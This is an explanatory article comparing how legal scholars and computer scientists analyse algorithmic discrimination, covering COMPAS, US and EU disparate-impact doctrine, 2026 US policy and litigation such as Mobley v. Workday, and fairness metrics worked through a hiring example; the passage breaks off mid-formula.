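# How computer scientists and legal scholars study algorithmic discrimination: framing, methods and collaboration

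## Two research communities and one shared problem

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated decision system disadvantages people because of, or in a pattern tied to, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. The problem is older than machine learning, in which computers derive decision rules from past data. In the 1980s, a London medical school screened applicants with a program whose rules came from the school's earlier admissions decisions. The program systematically disadvantaged women and people with non-European-sounding names. *Algorithmic discrimination* (Berendt, 2020) lists this case alongside later ones from job advertising and criminal justice.

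Computer scientists and legal scholars both study algorithmic discrimination. Computer scientists mostly measure how a model's outputs differ between groups and look for ways to reduce the differences. Legal scholars mostly ask whether a given use of a model breaks the law, who would have to prove it, and whether the law needs changing. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, collected 1,570 papers from the two disciplines and found that they focused overwhelmingly on North America and Europe.

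### Basic terms

A protected characteristic, which computer scientists often call a sensitive attribute, is a trait on which the law restricts differences in treatment. Which characteristics are protected depends on the country and the setting. The computer scientist Ruggieri and two colleagues listed race, colour, religion, nationality, sex, marital status, age and pregnancy among the grounds in US federal law. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues note in *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020) that the European Union's protections are set out in several directives, such as Directive 2000/43/EC on race and ethnic origin.

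US law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman. The nearest EU concept is direct discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others and lacks an adequate justification, as when an employer uses a strength test that few women pass for a job that needs little strength. The nearest EU concept is indirect discrimination. The US and EU concepts do not match exactly, but Berendt considers disparate impact and indirect discrimination close enough for the analysis of algorithms, and thinks this kind of discrimination is probably the more frequent today.

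US federal agencies are moving away from disparate impact in enforcement. In July 2026 the Education Department gave up its decades-old disparate impact standard for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and now counts a policy as discriminatory only where a school intends to discriminate. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on hiring. The EEOC enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute against employment discrimination. Neither step repeals disparate impact in employment, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991.

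Computer scientists' basic tool is the fairness metric, a formula that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups. One of the simplest, statistical parity, requires the same share of each group to receive a given decision. Ferrer and colleagues explain that if four in five applicants from the advantaged group get a mortgage, four in five from the protected group should too.

### Discrimination-aware data mining

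Computer scientists came to the subject through data mining, the search for usable patterns in large collections of records. In 1996 Friedman and Nissenbaum had already traced bias in computer systems to existing social institutions and attitudes, to technical constraints, and to the context in which people use a system. Berendt credits *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) with the first formal analysis of discrimination in data mining. The three researchers took their definition of discrimination from civil rights law: unfair or unequal treatment of people for belonging to a category or a minority, without regard to individual merit. They then asked when a rule that a program has extracted from a database, such as a rule for granting credit, is discriminatory in that sense.

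Pedreschi and colleagues showed that deleting protected characteristics from the data does not solve the problem when other background knowledge is available. Suppose a bank removes race from its records but keeps the postcode. A program may then learn to refuse loans to applicants from one district. The rule doesn't mention race, but anyone who knows that nearly all the district's residents are black can infer that it shuts out black applicants. American lenders did much the same by hand from the 1930s, using city maps on which surveyors had marked certain neighbourhoods in red, which gave "redlining" its name. The researchers defined redlining precisely, proved a result that connects discriminatory rules with apparently safe ones, and tested their approach on the German credit dataset, a public set of records about loan applicants.

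The paper appeared at KDD, a data-mining conference. In computer science, a paper in peer-reviewed conference proceedings is a finished publication. Much of the later work on fairness has appeared at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Authors sometimes follow up with a longer journal version, as Ruggieri and the same two colleagues did in 2010.

European computer scientists and legal scholars were in contact several years before the American controversy of 2016. *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011) presented a vision statement for interdisciplinary research. Its signatories included data-mining researchers from Pisa and Eindhoven and legal scholars from Bologna, Leiden, Rotterdam and Tilburg. Two years later, Custers, Calders, Schermer and Zarsky edited a multidisciplinary book on the subject.

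### The legal debate in the United States

*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Barocas and Selbst (2014), set off the debate among American lawyers. The two posted a draft in August 2014, and the *California Law Review* published the final version in 2016, the year most citations give. Writing about employment, they argued that Title VII might well permit data mining even where the patterns it finds reflect past prejudice.

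Lawyers took an interest in the article before it was printed. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, covered the draft as an attempt to map Title VII doctrine onto data mining. Barocas and Selbst also testified to the EEOC while the article was forthcoming. The biographies in that testimony show that the label "legal scholar" can fit loosely. Selbst had designed circuits as an electrical engineer before law school, and Barocas studied machine-learning techniques and worked directly with data miners.

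Students edit the *California Law Review*, as they do most general law journals at American universities. They select the articles and check the footnotes, and the articles are long by a computer scientist's standards (the version that Barocas and Selbst posted has 62 pages). Peer-reviewed law journals are more common in Europe, and one specialist journal, *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, also publishes computer scientists. Because the two fields tend to publish in different places, a researcher who searches only Web of Science will miss much of what lawyers have written. Lenders and Oloo used it as their main index of scientific papers, found little legal work in the results, and had to add HeinOnline, a database of mostly legal sources.

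### COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS that researchers in both fields still cite. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will offend again. *Machine Bias* reported that the tool's maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. Race was not one of the questions, and Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret. Judges in Wisconsin saw the scores at sentencing, while Broward County in Florida used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

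The reporters obtained two years of Broward County scores through a public records request. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explain that they matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. For most of the analysis, they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk score. But a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one reoffended.

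Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. As ProPublica summarised it, the company argued that the test predicted equally well for black and white defendants, and that the unequal errors resulted naturally from applying unbiased scoring rules to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica stood by its findings and asked outside experts for comment. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, thought the system might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's. Danielle Citron, a law professor, said the whole point of due process was accuracy and preventing false accusations.

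The technical response was a proof by Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. She worked from the same Broward County data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally predictive for both in Northpointe's sense cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it predicts perfectly. ProPublica and Northpointe had each described a real property of the same scores. Other researchers reached similar results at about the same time, and Lenders and Oloo see a notable rise in papers on criminal risk assessment in the following years.

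Courts and legal scholars reacted too. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the appeal of Eric Loomis, whose trial judge had cited his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not directly challenge the score because its workings were secret. ProPublica reported that the court cited the investigation in its ruling. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS at sentencing if they received written warnings about its limits and did not let the score determine the outcome.

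Three years later, Mayson opened her *Yale Law Journal* article, *Bias In, Bias Out*, with a quotation from the ProPublica story. She argued that the problem lies in prediction itself, because any forecast based on a racially unequal past carries that inequality forward, whether a judge or a program makes it. She also wrote that the technical literature on fairness and the legal literature on criminal risk assessment had "largely evolved on separate tracks". Her observation covers only one area of law, and her acknowledgements suggest some contact between the two fields, since she thanks the statistician Richard Berk, as well as Barocas and Selbst, for their input.

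The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) accept work from both computer science and law. Both conferences first met in 2018.

### Bias, fairness and discrimination

The two communities often use the same words to mean different things. To a statistician or a computer scientist, bias can be any deviation from a standard, and it need not be a fault. Ferrer and colleagues point out that an engineer may introduce it on purpose, for example by smoothing a model to compensate for flaws in the data. Lenders and Oloo dropped "bias" from their search terms because the mathematical sense brought in too many irrelevant papers. Lawyers usually use the word to mean prejudice. One of Barocas and Selbst's concerns about hiring models is that they may inherit the prejudices of the people who made the earlier decisions.

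"Fairness" in a machine-learning paper tends to mean that a model satisfies a particular metric, so a model can be fair by one metric and unfair by another. COMPAS was fair by predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe chose, but unfair by a comparison of error rates. Some technical authors are wary of this usage. Chouldechova cautions that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. For a lawyer, fairness may concern procedure and involve no comparison between groups. Loomis, for example, complained that he had no way to contest the score. The legal scholar Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, starts from the absence of any agreement on what fairness requires and finds the technical literature "littered with a multitude of measures".

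The two communities differ most in how they use the word "discrimination". In its neutral technical sense it means telling things apart, which Berendt notes is an essential feature of many algorithms; a search engine discriminates between relevant and irrelevant pages. In law, it is a judgement about conduct. Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that favours young people. Counting young and old recruits can establish that it favours the young, but whether it discriminates depends on whether the context justifies hiring more young people.

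Even a technical legal term can change meaning in computer science research. Chouldechova uses "disparate impact" for any penalty policy that has an unintended and disproportionate adverse effect on a group. This definition leaves out whether the policy is justified, which a US court would have to decide.

### A hiring example

Suppose a company uses a software tool to shortlist applicants for a job. The applicants are 200 men and 100 women, and the tool shortlists 100 of the men and 35 of the women. Suppose also that the company somehow knows which applicants could do the job, and that these are 120 of the men and 50 of the women. The tool shortlists 90 of these qualified men and 30 of these qualified women.

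| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| On the shortlist | 100 | 35 |
| Able to do the job | 120 | 50 |
| Able to do the job and on the shortlist | 90 | 30 |

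## How legal scholars analyse a discriminatory algorithm

A woman rejected by the shortlisting tool may suspect that it discriminates against women. A legal scholar would break her suspicion down into several points, each of which someone has to prove. Most legal writing on algorithms is about what those points are, whether anyone could prove them in a case about software, and what lawmakers should change if not.

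### Doctrinal analysis

Lawyers' standard method is doctrinal analysis, in which they work out from statutes, cases and principles what the law requires in a given situation. A paper on algorithms also needs a description of a system, real or invented. The scholar finds the rule that governs the situation and splits it into elements, the points that one side or the other must establish. The scholar then uses court decisions to see how judges have interpreted each element, applies the rule to the system, and reports who would win or why the outcome is unclear.

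Much of the difficulty is that judges disagree about what the law requires. Under Title VII, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that courts varied widely in how strictly they read "necessity". Some had looked for a "manifest relationship" between the trait and the job, others for a significant correlation with job performance. A scholar who prefers one reading for its results still has to justify it using the statute's wording, its purpose and the Supreme Court's earlier decisions.

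A legal paper usually ends by drawing a conclusion about liability, identifying a gap in the law or proposing a reform, and often does all three. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* traces the development of the US rules, explains why algorithmic selection fits them badly, and proposes a uniform framework for agencies and courts. Under that framework, judges would assess correlations with flexible tests of reasonableness, because tests of statistical significance are of little practical use for huge datasets. Burris (2022), in *A Title VII Dead End?*, analyses employee-monitoring software under disparate treatment and then disparate impact, and ends by proposing a negligence standard for employers' use of technology.

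Lawyers judge a doctrinal argument largely by whether a court could adopt it, so a scholar must support it with legal authority and address the cases that point the other way. Scholars also test rules on invented facts. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* takes the form of a court opinion about a fictional police department staffed by animals. An officer named Clawhauser removes race, sex and species from the personnel files, picks a measurable index of performance, and mines the files for traits that predict it. The files include each officer's favourite song by a particular pop singer. The invented facts isolate the legal question of whether successful prediction can justify a disparity when nobody knows why the prediction works. A computer scientist would want to know how often such a model occurs in practice, but for a doctrinal argument it is enough that the case is possible.

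### The hiring example under US law

Disparate impact entered US employment law through *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Supreme Court held that a power company could not demand a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests when these requirements shut out black workers and had no proven connection to the job. Congress later wrote the steps for proving disparate impact into Title VII.

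The plaintiff, the person who sues, begins by showing that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The tool shortlisted 50% of the men and 35% of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used in enforcement to flag ratios below 80%. The company might reply that the comparison should include only people able to do the job. Among them, the rates are 75% for men and 60% for women, a ratio of exactly 80%, so the rule no longer flags the tool. The two sides would argue over which pool is right based on earlier cases and the job's requirements, because arithmetic can't settle it.

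When the rejection arrives, the plaintiff has none of these figures and knows only her own result. American courts can make the company hand over its records in discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. But she has to allege enough to reach that stage, and the company may never have recorded applicants' sex. She must also show that the tool caused the disparity. If recruiters reviewed the applications too, their decisions might have caused it instead. Title VII relaxes this requirement only if she can show that the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis.

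Once the plaintiff has shown the disparity and its cause, the company must prove that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, asks in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* whether the screen measures what the job requires. In Barocas and Selbst's breakdown of this question, a court would ask whether the job calls for the trait the model predicts, whether the model really predicts it, and whether it does so accurately enough. Federal guidelines on employee selection require empirical evidence. The employer can show that scores correlate with job performance or that they measure a trait, such as honesty, that matters for the work.

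On the figures in the example, the company has a good case. Of the 135 people on the shortlist, 120 (89%) could do the job, compared with only 50 (30%) of the 165 whom the tool rejected. But the example stipulates who is able. A real company seldom finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, and it may judge ability by supervisors' ratings of existing staff. If the supervisors underrated women, a model that learned from their ratings will look accurate when the company checks it against more of the same ratings. Barocas and Selbst warned the EEOC that such a model will perform well on standard validity tests because the employer has no unbiased data for comparison.

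Even if the company proves its defence, the plaintiff can win by showing a less discriminatory alternative. According to Burris, the plaintiff must prove that the alternative exists, that it has a less adverse impact, and that the employer refused to adopt it. Suppose the plaintiff's expert found a version of the tool that shortlisted 90 men and 45 women. It would select 45% of each group and still shortlist 135 people. If at least 120 of them could do the job, the company would have trouble explaining why it needed the original tool.

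To find that version, she needs the model, the data and somebody who can search for alternatives. She also has to prove that the employer refused to use it. Barocas and Selbst point out that many employers use packaged software or rely on an outside firm, and lack the access they would need to improve the model. It is hard to accuse such an employer of refusing a better model, because its only real choice may have been between the product on sale and no data analysis at all.

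### The same example under EU law

If the company were in the European Union, the claim would fall under national laws that implement Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of men and women at work. The directive defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage. The employer can justify the provision, criterion or practice if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

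The claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The word "would" in the definition lets her argue, without producing the company's own selection rates, that a criterion is likely to disadvantage women. If she knew that the tool marked down applicants for gaps in employment, she could rely on general statistics about career breaks, but with an opaque tool she may not know the criterion.

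The EU Court of Justice has made some allowance for claimants in this position. In *Danfoss* (1989), it held that if a pay system wholly lacked transparency and a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired instead, but that a national court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information. Neither case involved software, so applying them to a shortlisting algorithm means arguing by analogy. This is typical doctrinal work, and it is reasonable here because an employer that cannot explain how its tool works is similar to one that will not explain how it sets pay.

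European applicants can also ask to see the personal data that a company holds on them, but one woman's file doesn't show the rates at which the tool selected men and women. Kim (2025), in *Algorithmic Governance and Nondiscrimination Rights in the Workplace*, finds individual data rights of limited use because algorithmic discrimination is systemic. She is more hopeful about broad regulatory oversight.

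If the court presumes discrimination, the company has to justify the tool. Finding capable staff is a legitimate aim, and the difference between 89% and 30% suggests that the tool is an appropriate means. To show that it is also necessary, the company must convince the court that no equally effective method would have disadvantaged women less. In the EU the company therefore bears the risk that such a method exists, whereas in the United States the plaintiff loses if nobody has found the version with 90 men and 45 women. The EU rule favours claimants on paper, but most European courts offer nothing as extensive as American discovery, and a claim may fail before the company has to justify anything.

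### Barocas and Selbst's argument

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* applies the steps of American discrimination law to data mining in general. The article and the testimony that summarises it support a conclusion that many lawyers found uncomfortable.

1. An employer who wants a program to find "good" employees must first define "good" as something measurable. Reasonable people will choose different definitions, and some of these disadvantage protected groups more than others.
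2. The program learns from past examples, which may carry the prejudice of earlier managers or include too few members of some groups. If an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges, the program can learn to do the same.
3. The details on file may describe some groups less well than others. A university's reputation says little about a person's skills, and reliance on it hides capable people who went elsewhere.
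4. Even accurate and relevant information can stand in for a protected characteristic. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. It dropped the factor, because residential segregation ties distance to race.
5. Employers seldom intend any of this, so plaintiffs will mostly need disparate impact.
6. An employer can defend a disparate impact by showing that its model predicts something relevant to the job, and prediction is what data mining is for.
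7. Plaintiffs will therefore lose many of these cases, including some in which past discrimination produced the pattern that the model found.

The analysis depends mostly on whether a model's ability to predict is enough for a successful defence. Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "too good" and those that are "not good enough". A model that uses commuting distance may be too good because its accurate predictions reflect an unequal world, and they think disparate impact law handles such models badly. Faulty models should be easier to challenge, since they might fail validation or the plaintiff might propose a repaired model as the alternative. But the plaintiff has to find the fault before they can describe the repair.

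The testimony assumes for the sake of argument that courts will apply the lenient standard of job-relatedness. Faulty models would fail a strict standard, under which a test must be a true minimum requirement for the job. Barocas and Selbst considered that remedy but thought it would almost halt data mining. Their conclusion therefore depends on a prediction about judges as well as on how machine learning works. The claims about data better support conclusions about what can go wrong than about how often it does, which neither author estimated.

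*Incomprehensible Discrimination* responds to their legal argument. Its fictional court requires the employer to explain why the model's scores correlate with job performance; showing the correlation isn't enough. No statute states that requirement, but a judge could adopt it by interpreting "business necessity", without new legislation from Congress.

*Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), by the law professor Nachbar, offers a broader reply. Nachbar thinks existing discrimination law already supplies most of the answers. He borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a side constraint, a rule that limits how people pursue a goal without being a goal itself. Farmers, for example, farm to produce food, not to maximise fairness. They must meet the law's minimum requirements as they do so, but they need not go further. Nachbar believes discrimination law works in the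 same way, and that computer scientists are wrong to treat fairness as a quantity for a program to optimise.

Nachbar also considers "disparate impact" a misleading name, because a disparity only triggers an inquiry into why the employer uses the practice. If a company can justify its tool, he considers the remaining difference between men and women legally irrelevant, whereas Barocas and Selbst see a gap in the law at this point. He also denies that anyone needs to look inside the model, since the law can hold a company accountable by making it justify what it does. This is a good answer to people who demand transparency for its own sake, but a weaker one to the problem of biased ratings, because a company can offer a sincere justification, backed by a validation study, that rests on the same prejudice as the model.

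### Anti-classification and anti-subordination

The disagreement rests on two views of what discrimination law is for. On the anti-classification view, the law forbids decision-makers to sort people by race, sex or another protected characteristic, whichever group benefits. On the anti-subordination view, the law exists to stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups in a lower position, whether or not anyone has sorted people by group.

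The two views lead to different judgments when the company tries to repair its tool. Suppose it lowered the passing score for women only, until 15 more of them reached the shortlist and both groups had a selection rate of 50%. Under anti-classification, the repair is wrong because a man and a woman with the same score could get different results. The original tool is acceptable on this view, provided it ignored sex and nobody chose it in order to exclude women. Under anti-subordination, the original tool is more troubling than the repair, especially if the scores reflect years of unfair ratings, and the repair can be acceptable.

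Barocas and Selbst concluded that the difficulty of reform reveals the tension between the two theories, and called for a wholesale re-examination of what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. Technical work intensifies this conflict. Xiang (2022) treats using protected characteristics, or proxies for them, as technically necessary for addressing algorithmic bias, but a strict anti-classification rule would forbid much of that use.

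American courts have leaned towards anti-classification. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Nachbar argues that employers still have some room to respond to disparities, because rejecting an old algorithm and adopting a new one are separate decisions under different legal requirements. On this view, a company that drops a tool because of its disparities has not yet treated anyone differently by race or sex, but it still has to be careful about how it chooses the replacement.

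### US law in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate impact enforcement a low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, released an opinion concluding that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the opinion limits liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

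The opinion changes every step of proof. The plaintiff would have to show that the practice itself, rather than outside factors or other practices, caused the disparity. The employer would only have to show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. An alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well. On this reading, the company in the example, with its figures of 89% and 30%, would win easily. The opinion takes anti-classification much further than Nachbar, who thought the existing law adequate.

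Courts don't have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel, but federal agencies generally do. In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That guidance had relied heavily on disparate impact.

Private plaintiffs can still sue, and an important pending case is *Mobley v. Workday* in the federal court for Northern California. Derek Mobley and other applicants accuse Workday, which sells hiring software, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge refused in 2026 to dismiss claims against the company. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10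 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want. It also reports the company's argument that it only sells the software and did not itself decide whom to hire. The class-action hearing is set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

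State law is changing too. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law to impose duties on companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the new act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Draft rules under the new act require meaningful human review of some automated decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the final rules will appear only shortly before the deadline. The state's attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In July, two months after the repeal, a federal proposal against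 state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

### Weak points of the legal method

Doctrinal papers rarely test a system. Legal scholars take the facts from journalists, vendors, court records and computer scientists, or use hypothetical ones. By 2021 Nachbar could find more than two hundred law review articles that mentioned COMPAS, but the error rates that made the tool famous came from ProPublica's reporters. Many legal questions don't depend on who gathered the facts. If a tool selects women at 70% of the rate for men, the analysis of who must prove what is the same whoever did the counting. But doctrinal analysis can't establish how many discriminatory tools there are or how widespread the harm is, so the source of the facts matters when a paper makes claims about the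 number of tools or calls for a new statute because the harm is widespread.

Legal writers also tend to treat "AI" or "the algorithm" as one thing, and the Workday filings show why this is a problem. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday told the court that two companies built the features using different training data, and that each customer enables and configures them itself. Workday has an interest in stressing these differences, since dissimilar practices make a class action harder to sustain, but Title VII does require a plaintiff to identify a particular practice. Selection rates for Spotlight would prove nothing about Fetch, and a validation study of one employer's settings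 might not hold for another's.

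## How computer scientists measure and reduce unfairness

A computer scientist who studied the shortlisting tool would start from the table of applicants. They would work out how often the tool is right and wrong about men and about women, change the tool to bring those rates closer together, and report how much less accurate the change made it. Every step must be exact enough for a program to carry out, but no court has to accept the argument.

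### The steps of a technical paper

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) follow the usual pattern. They took five public datasets, including the COMPAS records and the German credit data, each with an outcome to predict and at least one protected characteristic (sex, race or age). They chose three fairness metrics, trained four common types of model, and applied eight mitigation methods, which change a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a disparity. They compared results with and without mitigation on 44 tasks, each a combination of dataset, characteristic and model.

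Researchers reuse such benchmark datasets to compare new methods with older ones, though the prediction task may have little to do with any real decision. In Adult, the largest of the five with 45,222 people, the task is to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000. Employers and lenders don't base decisions on a predicted income, because they can ask for the actual figure. But the dataset has a clear outcome and columns for sex and race, which is most of what an experiment needs.

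### Four metrics and the hiring example

In the standard notation, A is the group a person belongs to, Y is the correct answer (1 if the applicant can do the job), and Ŷ is the tool's answer (1 if it shortlists the applicant). The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) means the share of group a that the tool shortlists. Each of the following metrics requires a share of this kind to be the same for men and women.

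- Statistical parity, or demographic parity, compares selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a). The tool shortlists 100 of 200 men (0.50) and 35 of 100 women (0.35).
- Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, the shares of able applicants who reach the shortlist: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a). These are 90 of 120 men (0.75) and 30 of 50 women (0.60).
- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, the shares of unable applicants who reach the shortlist: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). These are 10 of 80 men (0.125) and 5 of 50 women (0.10).
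- Predictive parity compares precision, the share of shortlisted people who can do the job: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a). This is 90 of 100 men (0.90) and 30 of 35 women (about 0.86).

The tool fails all four, but by very different margins. Selection rates and true positive rates each differ by 15 percentage points, while precision differs by only four. If a vendor reported only precision, the tool would look nearly fair.

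Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought statistical parity was seriously flawed. A company could satisfy statistical parity by choosing able men and picking women at random, as long as it shortlisted the same percentage of each. A perfectly accurate tool would fail it. In the example, that tool would shortlist the 60% of men and 50% of women who can do the job.

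Both objections assume that Y is correct. When Y comes from supervisors' biased ratings, statistical parity has an advantage over the metrics that Hardt and colleagues prefer, because it doesn't use Y and so can reveal disparities that those metrics can miss. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Ferrer and colleagues describe some metrics that don't compare group averages. Similarity measures require a model to treat similar individuals similarly, and causal measures use a diagram of causes to trace how a protected characteristic affects the output. But a similarity measure needs somebody to decide how alike two applicants are, and that person's bias can enter the calculation. A causal measure depends on a correct diagram, which may be impossible to draw when nobody knows how the attributes affect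 one another.

### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova's result about COMPAS applies to the shortlisting tool too, and a short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of a group that can do the job, which is 0.60 for men and 0.50 for women. In a group of n people, the tool shortlists TPR × p × n able applicants, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV (positive predictive value) stands for precision, every able person on the shortlist comes with (1−PPV)/PPV people who are not able. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of unable applicants, (1−p) × n, gives the false positive rate, FPR. This is the identity that Chouldechova used:

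FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

The calculation is 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.75 = 0.125 for men and 1 × 0.167 × 0.60 = 0.10 for women. The identity is purely arithmetic, so it holds for any tool that shortlists at least one able person.

Suppose the company improves the tool until the women's true positive rate and precision match the men's. Only p/(1−p) now differs on the right-hand side, so the false positive rates must differ too. If the company matches both error rates instead, precision must differ.

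| | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.90 |
| Women, present tool | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Women, true positives and precision matched | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.90 |
| Women, both error rates matched | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.86 |

There are two exceptions. If equal shares of men and women can do the job, the equation is the same for both groups. If the tool predicts perfectly, precision is 1 and the false positive rate is zero for both groups.

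Statistical parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. When both error rates are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates equals (TPR − FPR) multiplied by the difference in p, here 0.625 × 0.10, or about six percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups have the same p or if the tool shortlists able and unable people equally often, which would make it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines the two metrics because of their place in current practice, and also relates the conflict to legal frameworks.

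These results date from 2016 and 2017, when the argument over COMPAS was new. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a version for scores that express a probability. It set three conditions: a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in both groups, people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (the base rate is p). The proof does not depend on how the score is produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks by intuition.

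### How much the conflict matters

The theorem rules out exact equality, which few employers or regulators would demand. In the hiring example, a tool that shortlisted 38 of the 50 able women and 4 of the 50 others would have a true positive rate of 0.76, a false positive rate of 0.08 and a precision of 0.90. All three are within five percentage points of the men's figures. The present tool has larger gaps mainly because it recognises able women less well than able men, a problem that can be fixed without contradicting the theorem.

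Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, made this argument in general form. They counted the combinations of error rates and precision that satisfy the identity when the groups may differ by a set margin. With a margin of five points, they found many solutions as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then used an optimisation program to search five real datasets for lists of people that met all three criteria. For predicting employment in New York, the program found such lists at every length, whether they compared the sexes or four racial groups. For one Ukrainian school exam it found none at any length, although the base rates were close (4% for girls and 11% for boys).

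The experiment is weaker evidence than the counting suggests, because the program had everybody's true outcome when it built the lists. The experiment could therefore show that a fair list existed, but not that a model trained on past data would find it.

Later work measures the size of the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are accurate on average across the whole population. They add up the differences in what a score means for each group and the differences in the scores of people with the same outcome, giving more weight to cases where both groups are well represented. The sum always equals what they call the total unfairness budget:

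mean squared error × (group's share of positive outcomes − group's share of negative outcomes)

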